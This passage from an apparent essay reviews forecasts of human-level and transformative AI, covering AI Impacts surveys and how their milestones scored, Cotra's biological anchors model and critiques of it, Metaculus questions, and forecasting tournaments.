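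Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would not give a useful forecast, because a few people answer with enormous numbers. Among respondents asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 50% likely, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For full automation, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
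|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows follow AI Impacts' method (Adamczewski's rerun puts full automation slightly earlier than the published 2116). The third uses the method Adamczewski prefers, which treats HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question. The same answers can therefore produce a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110, and newspapers and other writers have mostly repeated the earliest. Adamczewski is moderately confident that the two questions belong together, but has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean. Choosing between the median and the mean is a judgment about how seriously to take people who say 0% or 100%.

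The respondents also disagree more than a single date suggests. In Adamczewski's combined figures, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. On full automation by 2080 or 2100, they split into two camps, one near zero and one near certainty, so almost none of them held the view that the combined 50% date implies. They don't seem to have realised how much they disagreed. When AI Impacts asked some of them how far their views on HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot", according to Grace and colleagues.

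### The wording of the question

AI Impacts asks its timing questions in two forms. It asks half the respondents for the years by which the event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. It asks the other half how likely the event is to happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Someone with a settled view should produce the same probability curve in either form.

Respondents asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 50% likely gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked instead how likely it would be after a given number of years gave a median of 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40. After Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves, the wait for a 50% chance was 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, which separately give roughly 2040 and 2057.

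The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same effect, so it isn't limited to one sample. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, and they give both equal weight. One possible cause of the effect is that asking for a year implies the event will happen, while asking about a given year makes it easy to answer "probably not by then".

The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation is even larger. Besides the warm-up questions about particular jobs, Grace and colleagues suggest three other causes. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question. Some may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have read "automatable" as "automated" despite the instructions.

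When AI researchers named occupations likely to be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers, 91, was in computing and mathematics, followed by 77 in the sciences. Healthcare, management and the arts came next. The researchers often expected jobs like their own to be automated late, but AI has since advanced fastest in those jobs.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date in a third way. They asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, and extended that rate forward. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. The calculation assumed a steady pace, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. Allowing for that acceleration would have brought the date closer. The result is some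 reason to prefer the HLMI figure, because people know their own area best, but an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

### The thirteen-year shift

The predicted date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, as Grace (2022) pointed out in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* The date was 2059 in that first report and was later corrected to 2060. Forecasters in the collection of public predictions had kept placing human-level AI about thirty years away as time passed, but by 2022 the surveyed researchers had stopped doing so.

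Then the predicted date moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. AI Impacts had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, which could have changed the result, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. A statistical test on the fixed-probability answers found about a one in ten thousand chance of a difference that large between the two surveys arising by chance alone.

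Each survey used a new sample, so the results can't show whether individuals changed their minds. Sarma and colleagues note that surveying the same people repeatedly, in a standing panel, can track this.

Oddly, little else changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The predicted dates for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Respondents to the 2019 survey, however, had expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents did.

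The expected date for HLMI moved thirteen years while the dates for the steps towards it moved one, so respondents probably based their HLMI answer on a general impression of how fast the field is progressing rather than on those steps. Where people grew up or studied seems to affect that impression. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia still expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. Such an impression can be right, and in 2023 it moved in the direction that events have since taken.

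### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The surveys can be scored on their narrower tasks. Patrick Levermore did this for the 2016 survey in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), using the median respondent's probabilities for 32 tasks. Levermore judged that the respondents had expected nine of the tasks to be achieved by early 2023 and that ten had been. Their Brier score was 0.21. Their general sense of pace was about right, since multiplying all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

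The respondents were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known the total in 2016, and the respondents deserve credit for coming close to it. Levermore's method also rounded many of their probabilities down, which probably made their score somewhat worse.

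The median forecasts from 2016 placed 21 of the 32 tasks before the end of 2026. AI has clearly achieved about fifteen of those, including nearly all the language tasks. It is doubtful whether it has achieved the rest, which involve robots (folding laundry, assembling LEGO), video games played under strict conditions, and learning from very little material, such as picking up a language from subtitled films. AI has also achieved some of the tasks forecast for much later, decades before their median dates.

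| Task | Median date in 2016 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Doubtful |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Doubtful |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | About 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | About 2023 |
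| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | No known case |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Arguable in 2026 |

The Putnam is a hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. Whether AI has done the theorem task is arguable, because the question also required the machine to come up with the statements it proved, and people had posed the best-known problems that AI solved in 2026.

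The respondents expected milestones in robotics and games too soon and those in language and mathematics too late. These errors roughly cancelled out in the first seven years, so the respondents got the overall pace right. The errors cancel less well now, because the prediction for the Putnam was 25 years out and the one for laundry was only a few years out.

### The missed forecast about mathematics

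Respondents in 2023 thought most of the listed tasks would be feasible within ten years. The exceptions included wiring a new house (17 years), researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper (19), proving theorems fit for top journals (22) and, last of all, solving a long-standing problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem (27 years, or 2050).

According to Todd, the December 2024 survey's median forecast for AI solving a Millennium-type mathematics problem was about 2054, slightly later than in 2023 if the two figures are comparable. This was an exception to AI Impacts' headline for the survey, which was that advanced AI would come "sooner than we thought". That same month, on 20 December, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which scored about 25% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored 2%.

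The Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. It is a better test of the forecast than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because people contributed more to that proof. Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The forecast was off by about 28 years, and by slightly more under the survey's own definition of "feasible". AI Impacts told respondents that a task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A problem that a laboratory solved in September 2026 had presumably become feasible by some point in the preceding year, perhaps as early as autumn 2025.

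Missing a median date doesn't necessarily make a forecast bad, but the surveyed researchers can have given very little probability to a solution this early. A forecaster who expected a constant chance each year and a 50% chance by 2054 would have given about a 4% chance of a solution within 21 months. The same forecaster would have given about 7% by the end of 2027, which matches the forecast from Todd, who was more bullish than most. The surveyed researchers therefore did no worse at foreseeing this than a well-informed optimist. A single freak result doesn't explain their miss either, because many other problems were solved within weeks.

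The researchers of 2023 and 2024 seem to have repeated the founders' mistake, with the opposite effect. They apparently ranked tasks by how hard they are for people, and so put last the problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. They expected a robot to wire a house ten years before AI solved one of those problems. AI has already solved one, but robots do not yet wire houses. Mathematics suits machines partly because a computer can check a proof, which gives a model a clear signal to learn from.

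The error about mathematics is weaker evidence against the date for HLMI than it might seem. HLMI depends on the last task to be automated, which may well be a physical one, so a survey could be thirty years too late about mathematics and still be right that HLMI will arrive in 2047. The error casts more doubt on the respondents' dates for research work, including AI research, because those dates rested on the same ranking.

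### Why specialists got it wrong

The obvious explanation is that most respondents were answering outside their specialism. Each was randomly assigned four tasks from the list of 39, and each task received around 250 estimates. Few of those respondents can have worked on AI for mathematics. A researcher who works on image recognition or recommendation systems may know little more about automated proof than an interested outsider.

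They also spent little time on the questionnaire, which covered many subjects and which AI Impacts kept short by asking each person only part of it. People who answer quickly tend to contradict themselves, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found plenty of examples in *AI Impacts Survey*. For instance, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI. Mowshowitz objected that a machine that beats people at everything, and works in a completely different way, would be vastly better from the first day. His objection depends on what "vastly" means, because a machine could in principle be only slightly better than people at its weakest tasks. The differences in answers between question forms are stronger evidence that many respondents had no settled view.

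Finally, the survey respondents are researchers and not forecasters, as Grace and colleagues say. But general forecasting skill would probably not have made the mathematics forecast accurate. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress by more than the AI experts did.

Critics have also questioned whether the researchers who reply are representative. AI Impacts reached 18,459 working addresses in 2023 and got answers from 15% of them, so the other 85% could hold different views. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this fairly well. It explains that the organisers wrote individually to every author they could contact, paid people to take part and sent many reminders. They kept the topic vague in the invitation, so a researcher who thought talk of human-level AI was silly would not have known to ignore the email. Grace and colleagues also found that most groups they could check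 responded at similar rates. When one critic proposed paying a smaller sample $100 each, the reply was that an earlier trial of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

Other critics would rather rely on the few people who have thought about AGI for years. That would bring back the selection problem of the public predictions, because optimists are more likely to choose to work on AGI. The early dates predicted at AGI conferences are an example. If AGI does arrive within the next few years, though, those optimists will have been closer than the representative sample.

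The surveys' defenders claim little about their accuracy. Grace and colleagues write that researchers' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth" and call them one piece of the puzzle. The 2016 milestone predictions support that claim, because they were about right on average over seven years. Large samples and careful recruitment make the surveys representative, but they don't correct a mistake that most of the field shares. Doubling the number of respondents in December 2024 would have made the estimated date more precise but still wrong.

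## Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast from the computing power of the brain

The researchers in these surveys did not have to explain their dates. Ajeya Cotra, then at the American foundation Open Philanthropy, instead built a model in which readers could inspect and change every number. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. She pictured a system that could do almost all the work people do remotely, especially scientific research. Her target is easier to reach than HLMI because it excludes manual labour.

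Like Moravec, Cotra started from the brain's computing power, but she also counted the computation needed for training. She posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020 and asked people not to spread its charts, because it might contain errors. It still became one of the most influential AI forecasts of the decade.

### The anchors and their weights

Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. She estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative system would need ten times as much, 10^16, because AI designs in 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain.

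The computation needed to train a neural network of that size is the FLOP per second of experience, times the length of one training example in seconds, times the number of examples. Cotra calls the length of an example its horizon, meaning how long the system acts before it gets feedback on how well it did. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second, while learning a profession by trial and error might have a horizon of years. With a horizon of 32 seconds and about 22 trillion examples, training takes 10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

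Cotra was very unsure about the horizon, so she used three versions of this calculation. She added three other comparisons with biology and gave each of the six a probability of being the right guide.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes by age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
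| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Everything our ancestors' nervous systems computed | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10,000 operations a second. With 10^21 ancestors alive at any time for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 operations.

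Cotra also ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019, and if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already.

### From operations to a year

The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, shows how Cotra turned a number of operations into a date. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required operations every two years, up to a thousandfold reduction. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and twice as much every two and a half years. She also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

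| Year | FLOP needed | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^33 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 13 million times |
| 2030 | 9 × 10^32 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^27 | 100,000 times |
| 2040 | 3 × 10^31 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^30 | 6 times |
| 2044 | 3 × 10^31 | $430 billion | 8 × 10^19 | 3.3 × 10^31 | None |

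On this path, somebody could afford to train transformative AI in 2044. The full model repeats the calculation for every requirement under each anchor and, for each year, adds up the probabilities of the requirements that are affordable by then. The total reaches 50% a few years after 2044, partly because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was right.

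Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the 2020 result as a probability of about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* gives it as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra also ran the model with conservative and aggressive settings, which gave medians of 2090 and 2040 respectively, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

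### Cotra's revisions

By August 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her most important reason was that automating most of AI research might be enough, because progress would then speed up so much that automation of the rest of science would soon follow. The 2020 and 2022 medians are therefore for rather different systems, and part of the ten-year shift comes from requiring less of the AI.

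She also no longer thought that the first transformative systems would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. She gave significant weight to the possibility that scaling up language models alone would be enough. She had also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten.

Cotra acknowledged opposing pressures on her judgement. Large changes to her forecast would make her earlier work look unreasonable, which was a reason to change it too little. But she also felt pressure towards earlier dates, because most of her friends expected AI soon and she heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early.

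Cotra now works at METR, a research organisation that measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, and thought this much more likely within three to five years.

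### How the inputs turned out

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can score the median yet. Most of the inputs can be scored.

| Input | Cotra's 2020 assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | About 5 × 10^26 (xAI's Grok 4) |
| Cost of that run | $1 billion | About half a billion |
| Computation per dollar in 2020 | 10^17 FLOP | Nearly ten times more |
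| Growth in computation per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | About the same |
| Improvement in algorithms | About 30% a year | About 200% a year |

Cotra's forecast for the largest training run was very accurate, though partly because companies spent less than she expected while each dollar bought more computing power, and these two errors partly cancelled out. Still, it was not obvious in 2020 that budgets would grow so large. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her figures with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the median superforecaster expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost about $35 million. OpenAI had spent more than that on GPT-4 by early 2023.

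Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms would improve was badly wrong. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces it to a single study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2020 matching AlexNet was easy.

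Cotra's adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, and the choice of study accounts for the rest. She had warned that she had done "very little research" on this input and spent less time on it than on any other. Readers noticed the problem early, and one asked in the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* about newer evidence that algorithms were doubling in efficiency every year.

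Some of the anchors can also be roughly tested. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Alexander estimates that effective computing power, counting both hardware and algorithms, has since grown by a factor of 10.7 a year. At that rate, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 are equivalent to about 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is about a tenth of the median for the short-horizon anchor and a hundred times the median for the lifetime anchor, which therefore looks too low.

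Alexander goes further and rules out the shortest horizons, because METR has shown that models can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes. But METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples used in training. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, yet they can now finish tasks that take people hours, which if anything supports Cotra's suggestion that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to long ones.

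### Alexander's review and the replies

Alexander argues that Cotra got nearly everything right except the date. She predicted that AI would improve smoothly as computation grew, when many people doubted it. He describes two later revisions of her model. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put growth rates measured by the research group Epoch AI into Davidson's version and got 2030. In Cotra's and Davidson's models, the effective computation for training grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, a third of the actual rate.

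Besides misjudging the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, Cotra made the mistake of limiting the total improvement until 2100. The limit ranged from a hundredfold to a hundred-thousandfold, depending on the anchor, and was a thousandfold for medium horizons. At 200% a year, algorithms would have reached that thousandfold limit by the end of 2026. On the path worked out above, correcting the yearly rate but keeping the limit leaves the date at 2044, because the computing requirement only reaches the same minimum sooner. Removing the limit as well brings the date forward to 2033. Alexander's conclusion that correcting the algorithmic estimate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones therefore seems too generous.

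*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the method. It argues that multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, because some errors cancel, but fails when one of the guesses has nothing to do with the answer. It gives the nematodes as an obvious example. The reply also rejects Alexander's defence that the highest and lowest anchors balance each other, so that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. If an economist's growth forecast included a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of helpful aliens, it argues, the two might balance, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast.

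The comparison is somewhat unfair. Cotra included evolution as a very high estimate of the computing power training could require, and gave it a weight of only 10%. Her main anchors are based on measured relationships between the size of neural networks and the data they need.

The reply also argues that the way AI improves has changed, because since 2024 developers have gained a lot by letting models compute for longer when they answer, which Cotra's 2020 model did not include. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter partly defends Cotra on this point, arguing that longer answers gave about two years of progress almost for free but soon become more expensive than hiring people.

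David Schneider-Joseph made a more damaging criticism, which Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged how far 2020 algorithms fell short of the brain partly by comparing other technologies with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same result in 2000 or 2040, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020 in particular. The model needs a starting year because it lowers the computing requirement with each later year of progress. If the requirement halves every two years, starting twenty years earlier or later changes it a thousandfold.

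### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, attacked the approach in a dialogue published in December 2021. He argued that people had tried for decades to estimate AI dates from biology and had never succeeded. In his view, the brain and a computer program may use computation so differently that we can't estimate how much one needs from how much the other needs. He also expected researchers to find new methods whose effect could not be modelled as a steady rate of algorithmic progress, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price but many people could by 1920.

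*Bio Anchors* includes Alexander's paraphrase of the argument that somebody will still be publishing a biological estimate of "30 years away" two years before AI arrives. Kurzweil in 1999 and Cotra in 2020 both gave dates about thirty years ahead, but Moravec gave ten years in 1976, and Legg, who also relied on hardware trends, gave less than twenty in 2009. The claim that the method had never worked was also premature, because Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts were not yet due in 2021. Both now look more accurate than most surveys from the same period, although neither has come true yet.

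Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy when it commissioned the report, replied that Yudkowsky had misread its purpose. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but thought the method could still set rough limits. For example, if training on the scale of evolution would very probably be enough to produce transformative AI, then the date when somebody can afford that training is a rough latest date. This is a reasonable use of the upper anchors, and nothing since has counted against it. The model did much worse as a guide to the earliest plausible date, because it gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

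Yudkowsky expected AI before the 2050s because either existing methods would produce results quickly or people would invent better ones in the meantime. Alexander thinks he was right to expect AI earlier than Cotra did, because better methods might be invented. So far they haven't been needed, because existing methods have produced results quickly. *Contra Alexander's half-defence* simply declares Yudkowsky the winner, but he gave no probabilities by year to score against Cotra's. His argument was a good reason to move her date earlier, but it doesn't show by how much.

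### One parameter and several decades

The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the report's apparent complexity hid its dependence on one or two inputs. He mainly had the price of hardware in mind, but mentioned algorithmic progress as another weak point. Recalculating the medium-horizon path shows which errors matter:

| Change to the assumptions | Year when training becomes affordable |
|---|---|
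| None | 2044 |
| Ten times more computation needed | 2052 |
| Ten times less computation needed | 2040 |
| Algorithms improve 200% a year, with no limit | 2033 |

As with Moravec's forecast, a tenfold error in the brain's estimated computing power matters less than an error in the growth rate. Most of the report concerns how much computing power human-level AI would require, and Cotra spent the least time on the growth rate that mattered most.

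Cotra let readers vary the inputs, but she entered growth rates as single numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out in 2022 that this made the model overconfident. If Cotra had given algorithmic progress a range from 30% to 200% a year, the forecast would have been much more spread out, with a serious chance of transformative AI by the early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders challenge the core assumptions of such models and test how sensitive the results are, as happens with climate models.

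A model with this weakness can still be useful to someone who knows more about one of the inputs than its author did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, recalls replacing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time with the one he believed and getting a median of about 2030. He says that working through the model changed his mind, although he admits it is hard to be sure, and a sceptic would say that the result only reflected the opinions he put in. The AI Futures model, which he and his colleagues now use, replaces the biological anchors with METR's time horizons, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

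The model also makes mistakes easy to find. Crox could replace Cotra's and Davidson's growth rates one by one and see how each change affected the date, whereas nobody could tell which belief had caused the error when the surveyed researchers turned out to be wrong about mathematics. But his 2030 date is also a forecast, and it assumes that computation and algorithms keep improving at the pace of the early 2020s. If transformative AI arrives after 2040, Cotra's uncorrected median will have been closer than the corrected one.

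## Forecasting platforms, superforecasters and expert panels

Forecasting platforms and panels collect probabilities from many people on smaller questions than Cotra's, such as what score AI will reach on a benchmark by the end of next year. They rank or pay people by accuracy. Many of these questions now have answers, which provide the best available evidence of how well anybody foresaw the AI progress of the 2020s, although few of the questions are about human-level AI.

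### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can answer a question about a date by drawing a probability curve over the years. The site publishes a median of everybody's curves, giving more weight to recent ones. People earn points only after the event, according to how much probability they had placed on the true date, so a distant question gives them little reason to take care. One such question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), has a closing date of 1 January 2200.

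A "weakly general" system must be a single program that can pass a typed Turing test at the level of the Loebner contest's silver prize, interpret pronouns with 90% accuracy when their meaning depends on common sense, match the top quarter of students on the SAT's math section, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus's other question, about a "general" system, has stricter conditions, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and can send it pictures and sound. It must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari when given a robot body, average 90% on MMLU (a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects), and score highly on programming problems.

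| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2032 (August) | About 2070 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| April 2022 | 2033 | – |
| March 2023 | About 2025 | About 2033 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The fall in April 2022 took about a week. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) connects it with three announcements: the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been training models inefficiently. But the post also notes that there had been four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade. Many Metaculus forecasters read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had just published a despairing essay, so they may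 partly have been reacting to one another's mood. The median had also been 2032 in August 2020, as a commenter noted under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), so the fall mostly undid an earlier rise.

Extrapolating from changes in the forecasts worked badly. In the discussion of *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, a reader calculated that the predicted date had moved 16 years closer per calendar year since the start of 2022. Extending that trend gave AGI by Halloween 2023.

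During 2025 the median for general AI moved in the other direction. On Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), it went from April 2030 in February, with 1,499 forecasters, to June 2033 by October, with about 1,800. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* warns that a combined forecast can move solely because different people are forecasting, so the addition of about 300 forecasters could account for some of the shift.

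Neither question had resolved when Metaculus showed the latest medians. That is odd for the weak question, because another commenter described its four tasks as almost solved in April 2022. Nobody seems to have put one system through all four tests. The Loebner contest no longer runs, and the rules exclude systems trained on ten or more SAT papers, which rules out almost any model trained on internet text. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting whether somebody will build and test a system that fits the rules.

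80,000 Hours calls the definition of general AI too strict, because it requires robotics, and also too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. The definition is closer to HLMI than most because it requires some physical skill, but it only asks for assembling a model car, while HLMI covers every task.

The median date forecast in March 2023 for weakly general AI has passed without the question resolving. This is only slight evidence against the forecast, which gave even odds of resolution by then. The median date forecast in 2020 for general AI has not yet arrived. If the current crowd forecast is right, that date was about forty years too late.

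### Steinhardt's contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for forecasts that people could check within a year. The forecasting company Hypermind offered $30,000 in prizes, and its forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score AI would reach on several benchmarks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

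| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Resisting doctored images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected AI to score about 50% on MATH in 2025, but it reached that level three years early. Their forecasts looked as bad as they did partly by chance, because Google published its result on the day the first ones came due. If Google had published a day later, the official score for 2022 would have been far lower, but progress would still have been much faster than expected.

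Steinhardt wrote afterwards that the forecasters had still predicted faster progress than he had, and that he thought he expected more progress than the typical machine learning researcher. Progress fell short of the forecast on one benchmark, which measured robustness, or how well a model handles images altered to fool it.

A study of a later Metaculus tournament, which also paid prizes, found a similar pattern over more questions. Open Philanthropy reports that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Overall, their forecasts only narrowly beat chance.

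### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American organisation that studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 169 participants: 80 superforecasters, selected for accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

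The institute paid participants for accuracy on questions with near deadlines. For distant questions, it rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say, on the theory that thoughtful people's forecasts are the best available proxy for the truth. It also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

The median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median expert expected it in 2046, using a definition similar to Metaculus's. Only 33 of the superforecasters answered, according to 80,000 Hours. They answered before ChatGPT existed.

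In 2025 the institute checked the questions that had resolved. Participants had given probability distributions for benchmark scores in June 2025 and for the year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute used these to calculate the probability each group had given to results like those that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
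|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% and 24.6%. You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent* gives the same averages but wrongly describes them as retrospective estimates.

On the olympiad alone, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both close to the worst possible. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. This ratio overstates how much better the experts were, because progress in language models drove all four results. It is still fairly strong evidence that the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters did, but it doesn't show that they understood it well, since they too considered three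 of the four results unlikely.

Neither group was significantly more accurate across all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects other than AI. The superforecasters still had their general skill, but they understood AI too little or gave too much weight to how slowly things usually change.

Samotsvety (2023), a small team of forecasters with an excellent record, knew the field better and gave much earlier dates. According to 80,000 Hours, in January 2023 its members put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28%. Their definition required only that a machine pass a hard adversarial Turing test, doing as well as a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. 80,000 Hours says this was the same definition Metaculus used, but Metaculus also required the machine to assemble a model car. Some of the gap between Samotsvety's date and the tournament's therefore comes from an easier target,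 and some from forecasting three months later, after ChatGPT had appeared.

### The AI Digest survey

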